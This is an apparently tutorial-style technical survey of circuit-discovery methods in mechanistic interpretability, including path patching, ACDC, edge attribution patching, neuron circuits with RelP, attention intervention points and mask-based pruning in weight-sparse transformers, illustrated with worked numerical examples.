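Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

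G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Giving each appearance its own copy makes it possible to change one path and leave the other three alone:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Let f₀ double its input and f₁ square its input. With x = 1, the output is f₁(3) + f₀(1) + x = 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. The analyst replaces some of the copies with 0, their value on another input.

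| Replaced | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 12 | |
| f₀ as a node (x₁ and x₃) | 2 | −10 |
| the path through f₀ and then f₁ (x₃) | 4 | −8 |
| the path from f₀ straight to the output (x₁) | 10 | −2 |

The node test shows that f₀ matters, and the path tests add that it matters mostly through f₁. Testing every path is impractical in a larger model, though, because the number of paths doubles with every layer. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, which makes about 17 million paths even if each layer counts as one unit, so a researcher has to begin with a hypothesis about a few of them.

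Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the usual explanation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. For example, if "Nathan" has already appeared, they help the model predict "athan" after a later "N". In the usual explanation, an earlier head labels each token with the token before it, and the induction head looks for the label that matches the current token. They tested this in a two-layer model without MLPs, on a scale where 100 per cent means no change in the loss on any example and 0 means the explanation does no better than treating the induction heads' inputs as irrelevant. The usual explanation scored 28.2 per cent. The score rose to 55.2 per cent when they added paths through the other first-layer heads and let the heads use a few more earlier tokens. It reached 73.5 per cent when they also added the paths by which one induction head seems to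 repeat earlier tokens regardless of context.

So the familiar explanation covered a fairly small part of what those heads did, which a list of the heads would not have shown. However, the score measures only whether the chosen paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority reproduces the result perfectly, so including the rest would not improve the score.

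### Searching all the edges

ACDC, the automated search method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, does not require a hypothesis about which paths matter. It tests each edge in turn by replacing the value the receiver gets from the sender with the sender's value on a corrupted prompt. If this increases the KL divergence from the full model's prediction by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Because the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, any layer can send information to any later layer. GPT-2 small therefore has about 32,000 edges even when the nodes are whole MLPs and the parts of attention heads.

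On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC tends to miss heads that work against the right answer, and its results depend heavily on the metric and the threshold. In one case, they also depended on the order in which it tried the edges.

It is also slow, because each edge needs its own run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the edges at once:

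score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge using the activation e that it carries and the gradient of the task metric L with respect to e. One run on each of the two prompts gives the two values of e, and a single backward pass gives the gradients. The analyst keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had already identified, even though it only approximates the effect that ACDC measures. On a small model, its estimates matched the results of actual patching only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. EAP also cannot use the KL divergence from the unaltered model as its metric, because that divergence is at its minimum before any edge changes, so all its gradients are zero there. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then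 ACDC on the remaining edges. They say that the compute ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but this looks like a slip, because ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes.

Scoring edges seems to find better circuits than scoring nodes, at least between large components. Arora and colleagues list results on Llama 3.1 from a public benchmark that measures how far circuits of different sizes fall from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. Random selection gets 0.74, attribution patching on nodes gets 0.45, and edge attribution patching (EAP) gets 0.08. Some of the gap between the last two probably arises because the benchmark defines size as a share of the model's edges, which penalises a method that must keep or drop all of a node's edges together.

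Edges bring problems of their own:

- A single score per edge hides interactions. As *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out, patching a downstream edge can overwrite the effect of patching an upstream one, so the importance of each depends on whether the other is intact.
- The answer is less likely to be unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that when researchers evaluate circuits by their sending components, many different sets of edges look like one faithful circuit. Testing edge by edge reveals the redundancy, and the paper concludes that a single discovered circuit is weaker evidence than it seems.
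- The result depends on the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found edge circuits by substituting values from a corrupted prompt. When the researchers switched to mean ablation, the circuits for a Python documentation task scored 0.00 in two models, while one in a third model still scored 0.92.

The larger obstacle is scale. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that edge methods become intractable on large models and mostly cover only connections between whole heads and MLPs. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, which makes about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers at one token position. In practice, an analyst who wants neuron-level circuits has to choose good nodes before looking at edges.

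### Hidden units against MLP outputs

This is the order that Arora and colleagues follow in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their main question is where in the MLP to put the nodes. Llama's MLP computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), m = W_down h

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The analyst can intervene on the hidden units h or on the output m, the vector that the MLP writes to the stream. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE units had generally used m.

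The task is subject–verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each of the four templates has 300 pairs of prompts for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. The metric is the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

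For each type of node, Arora and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect, keep the top k, and set the others to their mean activations. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. They score the circuit by faithfulness, as in the toy network, and by completeness. Completeness is the same baseline-corrected ratio, but with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Both are ratios of averages, so a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can still have a faithfulness of 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned about this kind of cancellation.

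Circuits built from MLP hidden units were a hundred times smaller than circuits built from MLP output channels in both Llama and Gemma 2 2B, and the results for Gemma 2 9B were consistent with this. Llama has 3.5 times as many hidden units as output channels, so its circuits were not smaller because there were fewer units to choose from.

The likely reason is that the hidden units form a privileged basis, because SiLU and the multiplication act on each one separately before W_down mixes them. If singular and plural prompts differ in a single neuron, one node in h captures the difference, but W_down spreads it over up to 4,096 channels of m, and the circuit must include most of them.

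The paper's statistics fit this hypothesis, though they don't rule out other explanations. The estimated effects of hidden units vary more than those of output channels and have more extreme values, so a few units account for more of the total effect. The important hidden units are also spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, whereas the important output channels are concentrated in the last two.

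### What RelP adds

The first ranking used integrated gradients, which moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the opposite prompt to its actual value, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. This took ten backward passes, and neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE units.

RelP (relevance patching) multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient taken in a simplified copy of the model. For each prompt, the copy holds constant the divisor in RMSNorm, the attention pattern, and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. The copy gives the same output as the model on that prompt, but its gradients are better behaved.

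In the example, a fixed divisor makes the contributions of A and B to C's reading exactly 0.6 and 0.4, so they add up to the whole. The real ablations gave 0.55 and 0.35.

RelP also halves the gradient at the product in the MLP, because multiplying each input by its gradient would otherwise count the product twice. Suppose a hidden unit's gate input is 2 and its other input is 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so h is about 5.28. Without the halving, the gate and the other input would each be credited with 5.28, for a total of 10.56, which is twice h.

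Arora and colleagues used RelP to rank neurons for the circuit of about 200 neurons, which was nearly perfect on both faithfulness and completeness. They used the simplified copy of the model only to choose the units and tested the circuit by ablation in the real model, so an error in the approximation can make the circuit larger than necessary but cannot inflate its score.

At this intervention point, neurons were about as good a basis as SAE units. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream. The SAEs had eight times as many units as the residual stream has channels. A circuit could include an SAE's whole reconstruction error as one node, which if anything makes the SAE node counts look too low. In Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with four times as many units did not give noticeably smaller circuits. The paper doesn't include transcoders in these measurements,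 though they are a stronger alternative to neurons than SAEs are for tracing how an MLP computes something.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), from another group, reports a less encouraging comparison of neuron-level circuits with circuits of whole components in Llama-3.2-1B, on the task of choosing the right name. With the best ranking method, the neuron circuit alone reproduced 0.24 of the behaviour, compared with 0.35 for the component circuit. With a cruder ranking, the neuron circuit scored −0.35, so the model favoured the wrong name. The tests used a single random seed and zero ablation, which is harsher than setting units to their means. Still, they suggest that the performance of small neuron circuits depends on the ranking and the ablation as well as on the choice of hidden units.

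### What the neuron circuits leave out

The edges are much less sparse than the nodes. Arora and colleagues scored the edges between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. RelP can measure one neuron's total effect on another, including paths through neurons in between, or, if gradients through the intermediate MLPs are blocked, only its direct effect. Direct effects worked better, but exceeding 80 per cent faithfulness still took about 100,000 edges, which is too many for a person to look through, although 200 neurons would be manageable.

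They also traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons. They manually picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Intervening on a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

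These are good causal tests of the 23 neurons, but they provide little evidence about the other 234. The researchers also manually removed 12 neurons because they were active in every circuit and at many token positions. In this experiment, RelP compared each activation with zero, so a neuron with a large constant value could rank high without carrying any information about Dallas, much like the second unit of the toy network under zero ablation.

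The main limits Arora and colleagues list are that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret and that their code is slower than it could be. They want better ways to group neurons and to describe them automatically. In their addition experiments, for example, one neuron matters to the answer almost only when the sum ends in 7, but its automatic description mentions year formats and US presidents.

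Like the circuits of the Sparse Transformer, these circuits have no nodes for attention. In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" mostly respond to the number of the noun, and those at "cars" respond to the form of the upcoming verb, but the circuit omits the attention head that carries the number from one word to the other. Because RelP holds the attention pattern constant, its scores cannot explain why that head attended to "secretaries" rather than another word.

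## Choosing intervention points in attention

The neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement have no node for the attention head that carries the grammatical number of "secretaries" to the verb. To include that step, an analyst must decide where in the attention computation to intervene.

### Seven places in one head

Suppose an attention head has a single query, key and value channel. At the last of three tokens, the query is 1, and the three tokens have keys (4, 0, 0) and values (2, 0, 0). The scores are the query times each key, or (4, 0, 0). The softmax gives the first token a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 2), about 0.965, and the other two about 0.018 each, so the output is 0.965 × 2, or about 1.93.

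| Place, in order of computation | Value here | Question that overwriting it can answer | Output if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query at the current token | 1 | Does the current token affect where the head attends? | 0.67 |
| Key at token 1 | 4 | Does some property of token 1 attract the head's attention? | 0.67 |
| Value at token 1 | 2 | Does the head copy this information from token 1? | 0 |
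| Attention score for token 1 | 4 | Does the match between these two tokens matter, whichever channels produced it? | 0.67 |
| Attention pattern, weight on token 1 | 0.965 | Does it matter that the head attends to token 1, for whatever reason? | 0 |
| Output of the head | 1.93 | Does the head do anything useful at this token? | 0 |
| Summed output of all heads in the layer | depends on the other heads | Does this layer's attention matter at this token? | 0 |

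Without the key, all three scores are 0 and attention becomes uniform. The first token still gets a third of the weight, so the output is about 0.67. Without the value, the head attends to the same token as before but has nothing to copy.

Intervening on key nodes and on value nodes therefore tests different claims. An important key shows that the head uses a property to find a token, while an important value shows that the head passes a property on. These properties can differ. For example, a head may look for any quotation mark and copy which kind it is. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) searches for features that do both and lists this choice as a weakness, because the features that matter for the value may not be the ones that set the attention score.

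The sizes of these effects depend on the prompt. With 100 tokens instead of three, and all the other keys still at 0, the intact head would output 0.71, and removing the key would reduce this to 0.02. Removing the key reduces the output by 65 per cent on the three-token prompt and by 97 per cent on the 100-token prompt.

The effects of intervening on the query, key or value also depend on the type of ablation. Suppose the value is −2 on a second prompt, its mean over the dataset is 0, and the query is 1 on every prompt. The outputs on the two prompts differ by 3.86. Freezing the key at its mean makes attention uniform and reduces the difference to 1.33. Freezing the value at its mean removes the difference. Freezing the query at its mean changes nothing, although setting it to zero changes the output as much as removing the key does.

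Scores and patterns need different treatment too. Setting a score to zero does not remove a connection, because e⁰ is 1. To remove it, the analyst can set the score to minus infinity, so that the softmax redistributes the weight among the other tokens, or set the weight in the pattern to zero and leave the other weights unchanged. If the second token had a value of 1, the first method would give an output of 0.5 and the second an output of 0.018.

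### Whole heads, inputs and channels

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researcher chooses the level of detail before the search. The nodes can be whole heads or separate query, key and value activations, and they can also be split by token position. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which have 432 separate query, key and value inputs and 27,648 single channels. For the head in the worked example, a whole-head node would show that the head matters but would not distinguish the finding from the copying.

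Gao and colleagues use single channels as nodes, which gives their usual model 6,144 attention nodes per layer. This would make little sense in an ordinary dense model, where a head's channels are as arbitrary as the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the head's queries and keys together, or rotating its values and adjusting W_O to match, doesn't change the model's output. The channels of the weight-sparse model are not arbitrary in this way, because AbsTopK acts on each channel separately and a rotation would fill in most of the zero weights.

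Even a whole head may be the wrong unit in a dense model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They trained the pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. One query piece responds to some forms of the verb "to be", and together with a key piece it detects "it" followed by such a verb. If many mechanisms are spread across heads like this, ablating one head damages parts of several mechanisms and leaves the rest of each intact.

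### Small heads and attention sinks

All the channels of a head add up to one score per token, so a head with several functions has to express them in one attention pattern. This may explain why Gao and colleagues found anecdotally that heads with 16 channels are more likely to have a single function. Scores in these heads are also easier to break down, because AbsTopK leaves on average about four of the 16 query channels and four of the 16 key channels active. If these were independent, only about one channel per score would be active on both sides. In GPT-2, which has 64 channels per head and no such limit, every score is a sum of 64 products.

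The attention sinks in some of these models make ablations easier to interpret. With a sink of b = 2, the head in the worked example outputs 1.71, and removing the key lowers this to 0.19. Without a sink, the head would still output 0.67 after the key is removed. The sink absorbs most of the weight that uniform attention would otherwise spread over the tokens.

A sink also lets the query control how much the head writes, which it cannot do otherwise. Suppose all three keys are 4 and all three values are 2. Without a sink, the weights always add up to 1 and the output is 2 whatever the query is. With the same sink, the output rises from 0.58 when the query is 0 to 1.91 when it is 1. One head in the bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues uses a strong sink in this way, as a threshold on how deeply a list is nested.

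### Tied and separate query and key nodes

Gao and colleagues gave queries and keys separate masks, which determine which nodes stay in a circuit, and later wrote that they should have tied the two. Query channel 3, for example, multiplies only key channel 3. If the analyst freezes that key channel at its mean, the query channel adds the same amount to every score, which the softmax ignores unless there is a sink. A match between a query and a key therefore usually takes two nodes in the circuit, though it does one job. A tied mask would keep or drop both nodes together, so the search would not have to find each one separately.

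Separate query and key nodes reveal some information that tied nodes would hide. In the circuit that closes quotations, the query channel seems to be constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the channel at one value across all the pretraining text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed it. So most of what the query contributes is a constant, and the choice of token depends almost entirely on the key. In the head with the threshold, the variation that matters is in the query. In both cases, a tied mask would show only that the query-key pair matters. It seems sensible to tie the masks during the search and test the two sides separately afterwards.

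A key's magnitude can matter as well as whether it is on. Gao and colleagues found key channels whose values grow steadily along the context, which makes the head attend more to recent tokens. Replacing such a channel with its mean removes this preference, even if the channel encodes nothing else.

### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Many methods for tracing circuits freeze the attention pattern computed on the prompt. RelP does this, and so do the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which trace influence between transcoder units. With the pattern frozen, a head's output is a linear function of its value vectors, so contributions from different sources add up.

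Freezing the attention pattern also removes the keys from the explanation. In the worked example, zeroing the value with the pattern frozen still reduces the head's output from 1.93 to 0, but zeroing the key changes nothing. The method would therefore attribute none of the output to the key, although zeroing the key when the pattern is not frozen removes about two thirds of the output.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) gives an example of this limitation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This edge is correct but not very informative, because the hard part is finding the right token to copy.

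Their remedy, QK attribution, uses the fact that a score before the softmax is a product of something at the query position and something at the key position. If SAEs describe the residual stream at both positions as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_i · W_Qᵀ W_K g_j) + terms for biases and SAE errors

Here a_i and f_i are the activation and direction of feature i at the query position, and b_j and g_j are the activation and direction of feature j at the key position. If the key of 4 in the worked head came from a "name" feature that contributed 3 and an "aunt or uncle" feature that contributed 1, the score would split into terms of 3 and 1.

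The analyst also needs to know which heads carry a given edge. With transcoders, this is hard because two units may be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore place SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. As is usual with SAEs, however, a link that passes through an MLP may hold only for one prompt.

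For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method shows that the heads combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required intervening in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads more than halved that number, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for those that stop attending.

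A yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana shows what a frozen attention pattern hides. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the later features receive input from rather generic features on the word "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen patterns would contain the heads' output, but not the comparison of colour and fruit that determines the answer.

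Kamath and colleagues' method explains attention scores but not attention patterns, because a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. They still have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. SAE errors can also block the trace. In a multiple-choice example, they found that heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid much of how the model computes that feature. Gao and colleagues add that an edge usually runs through too many heads to make a simple circuit.

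A coarser split of the score is sometimes enough. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits the query and the key each into an average part and a token-specific part, which gives four terms. The term with the average query and the token-specific key shows which tokens the head attends to regardless of the current token, as in the head that closes quotations. The term with both token-specific parts shows which pairs of tokens match.

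Other researchers replace the attention layer with sparse units, as transcoders do for the MLP. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) calls these units Lorsa heads. The paper combined them with transcoders in a two-layer transformer and recovered a circuit for induction, but the model was too limited to show much else. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool that draws circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, the tool lists the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention.

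### Splitting a score without training anything

SAEs and Lorsa heads need training, and they leave errors. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, take the directions directly from the head's own weights. They apply singular value decomposition to the matrix that combines W_Q and W_K. In GPT-2 small, this splits each score into 64 terms:

score = Σ_k σ_k (x · u_k)(v_k · x′)

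where x and x′ are the residual stream at the query and key positions, u_k and v_k are the directions that term k reads from them, and σ_k is a fixed strength. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms that together add nothing to the score. Usually 20 or fewer remain, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token mainly uses one term. A head that detects repeated tokens uses many, which makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens. The numbers were also small on ordinary text.

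These directions help identify which earlier heads set the score. On the task of picking the right name, Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head wrote along the directions in use. When they compared whole outputs instead, many heads seemed to contribute, and the known connections did not stand out. With the few selected directions, they needed only one run of the model per prompt and no altered prompts. After they kept only the most frequent edges, 52 per cent of the heads they found were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and these made up 69 per cent of that circuit's heads.

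They tested the edges by subtracting an earlier head's contribution along these directions. This typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1 per cent, yet for almost every edge they tested, removing it made the model worse at the task and strengthening it made the model better. The evidence covers only heads that put more than half their weight on a single token, and the trace leaves out the MLPs. The terms are also just directions, which need not have a readable meaning. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for directions that do, and reports some for categories of words and for binding, the matching of items that belong together.

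### Edges between token positions

A head can do relevant work at only one token in a prompt, but most automatic methods give each edge a single score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that result. An edge with a large positive effect at one token and a large negative effect at another can score near zero because the effects cancel. An edge with a small effect at every token can outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

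Both errors were common in GPT-2 small on the task of picking the right name. Among the top 1 per cent of edges, 17.1 per cent changed when Haklay and colleagues let positive and negative scores cancel across positions, compared with 3.9 per cent between different subsets of the data under the same scoring rule. The corresponding figures for the second error were 17.5 and 3.6 per cent.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, treats a head at each token as a separate node. Each such node has three kinds of incoming edge: the query at its own token, and a key and a value from every token up to and including it. To score one edge, the method does the following:

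1. It replaces that single query, key or value with its value from an altered prompt.
2. It recomputes the head's output exactly, including the softmax.
3. It multiplies the change in output by the gradient of the task metric with respect to that output.

The second step matters because the softmax flattens out. In the worked example, removing the key lowers the output by 1.26, but the gradient at the key predicts a drop of only 0.27. At an attention weight of 0.965, a small change in the key barely changes the weight.

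Prompts differ in length, so token 7 may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. In prompts about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span. They had a language model write the schemas and apply them. When they also gave it information about which tokens mattered to the model under study, the circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas written by people. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, which restricts the method to tasks with fairly uniform prompts.

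On three tasks, in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, circuits with positions reproduced the full model's top prediction at much smaller sizes than circuits without them. On the task of continuing a year with a larger number, the circuits with positions needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Part of this saving probably comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit without positions has to include each of its edges at every token.

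The masks of Gao and colleagues also apply to all tokens alike. This is probably less of a limitation in their case, because a key channel that is active only on quotation marks already picks out the relevant positions.

### Top-k on the attention scores

The Spark Transformer (You et al.) makes the attention pattern itself sparse by applying top-k to the scores before the softmax. It keeps roughly the 256 largest scores for each query and sets the others to minus infinity, so their weights are exactly zero. Scores set to zero would still have positive weights after the softmax. In the head from the worked example, k = 1 would give a pattern of (1, 0, 0) and an output of 2.

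The shrinkage from subtracting the estimated threshold does no harm here, because subtracting the same constant from every score does not change the softmax output.

In this design, half of the query and key channels determine the scores that go through top-k and the softmax, so changing one of them can change which tokens the head attends to. The other half produce a positive factor that multiplies each surviving weight, so the weights need not add up to 1. Changing one of these channels can only rescale the surviving weights. As with AbsTopK on activations, removing a key before top-k can let another token take its place.

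In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a retitled version of their work on sparse attention, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest that a fixed k may be a poor fit for interpretability. Top-k makes every query attend to at least one token, but in their GPT-2 model most queries attend to nothing. Only 0.22 per cent of connections remain, or roughly five per head on a text of 64 tokens. Imposing top-k on a finished model also damages its performance.

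Another method puts a gate on each attention connection, and the gate is more likely to open when the connection's score is higher. A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero without redistributing it to other tokens. A head can therefore switch off completely, whereas an attention sink lets it do so only approximately. Training penalises open gates, with a target loss of 3.50 for GPT-2 (3.48 before) and 2.29 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo (2.25 before).

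After fine-tuning, explaining 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer took up to four times fewer heads. But these circuits describe the fine-tuned model, and its similar loss does not show that the original model attends to the same tokens for the same reasons.

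## Pruning the model down to a circuit

A weight-sparse transformer with eight layers has 180,224 nodes, but a task such as closing a quotation should need only a handful of them. To find these nodes, Gao and colleagues attach an on-off switch to every node, freeze the model's weights, and train the switches so that the model still does the task with as few nodes as possible.

They wrote 20 Python tasks for this, each with two possible answers. In set_or_string, an early line creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must later follow the variable's name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the detail that decides the answer.

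### Learning which nodes to keep

Each node i gets one learned number τ_i between −1 and 1, which applies to every prompt and every token. The node is in the circuit if this number is above zero:

m_i = 1 if τ_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

x̃_i = m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) μ_i

Here x_i is the node's own activation, and μ_i is the fixed value that replaces it when the switch is off. Training minimises

L(τ) = L_task + λ Σ_i m_i

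where L_task is the cross-entropy loss on the task and the sum counts the nodes in the circuit. The factor λ is the price of a node. At λ = 0.0001, where the search for a good value starts, a node earns its place only if removing it would raise the task loss by more than 0.0001.

The procedure runs as follows.

1. **Start with everything.** The numbers τ_i start as random values close to 0.1, so practically every node begins inside the circuit.
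2. **Run the pruned model.** Each training step uses 64 pairs of prompts, with the switched-off nodes replaced.
3. **Update the switches.** The step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its true gradient is zero and teaches nothing. For the backward pass, Gao and colleagues substitute the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. This is called a surrogate gradient. After each update they clamp τ_i back into the range from −1 to 1.
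4. **Cut to size.** After training, they search by bisection for the number of nodes k at which the loss is exactly 0.15. This k can differ a lot from the number that training ended with.
5. **Recalibrate.** They fit a scale and a shift to the model's final logits, because the pruned model is often over- or underconfident.
6. **Tune the settings.** An automatic tuner called CARBS repeats the pruning with different values of λ, the learning rate and six other settings. It makes 256 runs for each combination of model and task, or 5,120 runs for one model on all 20 tasks. The first results are usually poor, and they improve dramatically by the end.

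Step 3 is closely related to attribution patching. The estimated effect of switching node i on is (x_i − μ_i) times the gradient of the task loss at that node, which is an attribution score with the mean in place of the corrupted value. If a node's value is 3, its mean is 1, and the gradient is −0.01, switching it on should lower the loss by about 0.02. This is 200 times the penalty for including the node, so the update raises τ_i. Nodes outside the circuit are updated too, because the sigmoid's slope is about 0.2 even at τ_i = −1, compared with 0.25 at zero. A node dropped early in training can therefore return to the circuit.

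The target loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer, while guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69. Recalibrating the logits can determine whether a circuit reaches the target. If the right answer's logit is always 1 higher than the wrong one's, the loss is 0.31. Doubling all the logits lowers it to 0.13, though the circuit favours the right answer on every prompt either way. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether recalibration is principled in general.

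### What replaces a removed node

The value μ_i matters because it determines what information the circuit still receives from pruned nodes. The table shows whether the model loses a node's information under each kind of replacement, using three made-up nodes and one pair of set_or_string prompts.

| Node encodes | Set prompt | String prompt | Mean over pretraining data | Lost with zero? | Lost with mean? | Lost with paired value? |
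|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the variable's type | 2 | −2 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| the variable's name | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | yes | yes | no |
| nothing (a constant) | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes | no | no |

The second row shows why Gao and colleagues rejected taking replacement values from paired prompts, as ordinary activation patching does. To answer correctly, the model has to carry the variable's name to the final token to look up the right variable. The two prompts in a pair share this name, though it differs between pairs. Swapping in a value from the other prompt therefore leaves the name intact, and the search can drop every node that copies it. In early experiments, this replacement made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying to read.

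Gao and colleagues set each pruned node to its mean over the pretraining data. If they used the mean over the task's own prompts, a node that is always 4 in these prompts and about 0 elsewhere would still be 4 after pruning. With the pretraining mean, it would be about 0, so the circuit has to include the node if the task needs it.

The third row suggests that zero ablation should give larger circuits than mean ablation, since the circuit must also include useful constants. The forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) reports the opposite from a replication on two-layer weight-sparse models trained on simple stories, where zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" after a name had around 10 nodes with zero ablation and roughly 100 with mean ablation. The post nevertheless suggests that mean ablation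 would have given more faithful circuits. A commenter reported generally finding smaller circuits with mean ablation, so the question is open.

One possible explanation is that zero is a normal value in these models and the mean is not. AbsTopK sets most units to zero on any one token, but a unit that is active on some tokens usually has a nonzero mean. Take two outputs of AbsTopK with k = 2:

- (0, −3.1, 0, 0, 0, 2.6, 0, 0)
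- (1.2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2.0, 0)

Their mean is (0.6, −1.55, 0, 0, 0, 1.3, −1.0, 0), which has four nonzero entries. In the full-size model, AbsTopK lets at most 512 of the 2,048 query channels be nonzero. If a circuit keeps three of these channels, mean ablation sets the other 2,045 to their means, most of which are probably nonzero. The masks act after AbsTopK, so the ablated model can keep more than 512 nonzero channels, which never happens in the model without ablation.

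It is hard to say how much harm this does. The replaced values are constants, so they carry no information about the prompt to later layers, and the sparse weights let only a few of them reach any one neuron. Gao and colleagues discuss the general objection that mean ablation pushes a model into abnormal states, and reply that such states should hurt performance much more often than they help, which would make circuits look too large rather than too small. That argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but pruning searches a huge number of masks for a low loss, so it could settle on one of the rare abnormal states that help.

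A stricter option is to give each removed node a random value from those it takes on the pretraining data. In their early results, Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

### How small the circuits are

Gao and colleagues compared circuit sizes in a dense and a weight-sparse model with about the same pretraining loss. They pruned both models for every task at a range of target losses. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given loss. Both models could reach lower losses with larger circuits.

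Size here means the number of edges, averaged over the tasks with a geometric mean so that one very large circuit doesn't dominate. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary mean of 505. Counting edges favours the sparse model. If ten neurons in a circuit read from the same 20 channels, a dense model has 200 edges between them, while a sparse model with four incoming weights per neuron has at most 40. The factor of 16 therefore combines fewer nodes with fewer connections per node. Both make the circuit easier to read, but the factor doesn't show how much each contributes.

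The replication counted nodes instead. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks, choosing a pronoun to match a name and a simplified version of picking the right person in a sentence. On the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a lesser margin. This supports the main result on natural language as well as code, though the replication used very small models and zero ablation.

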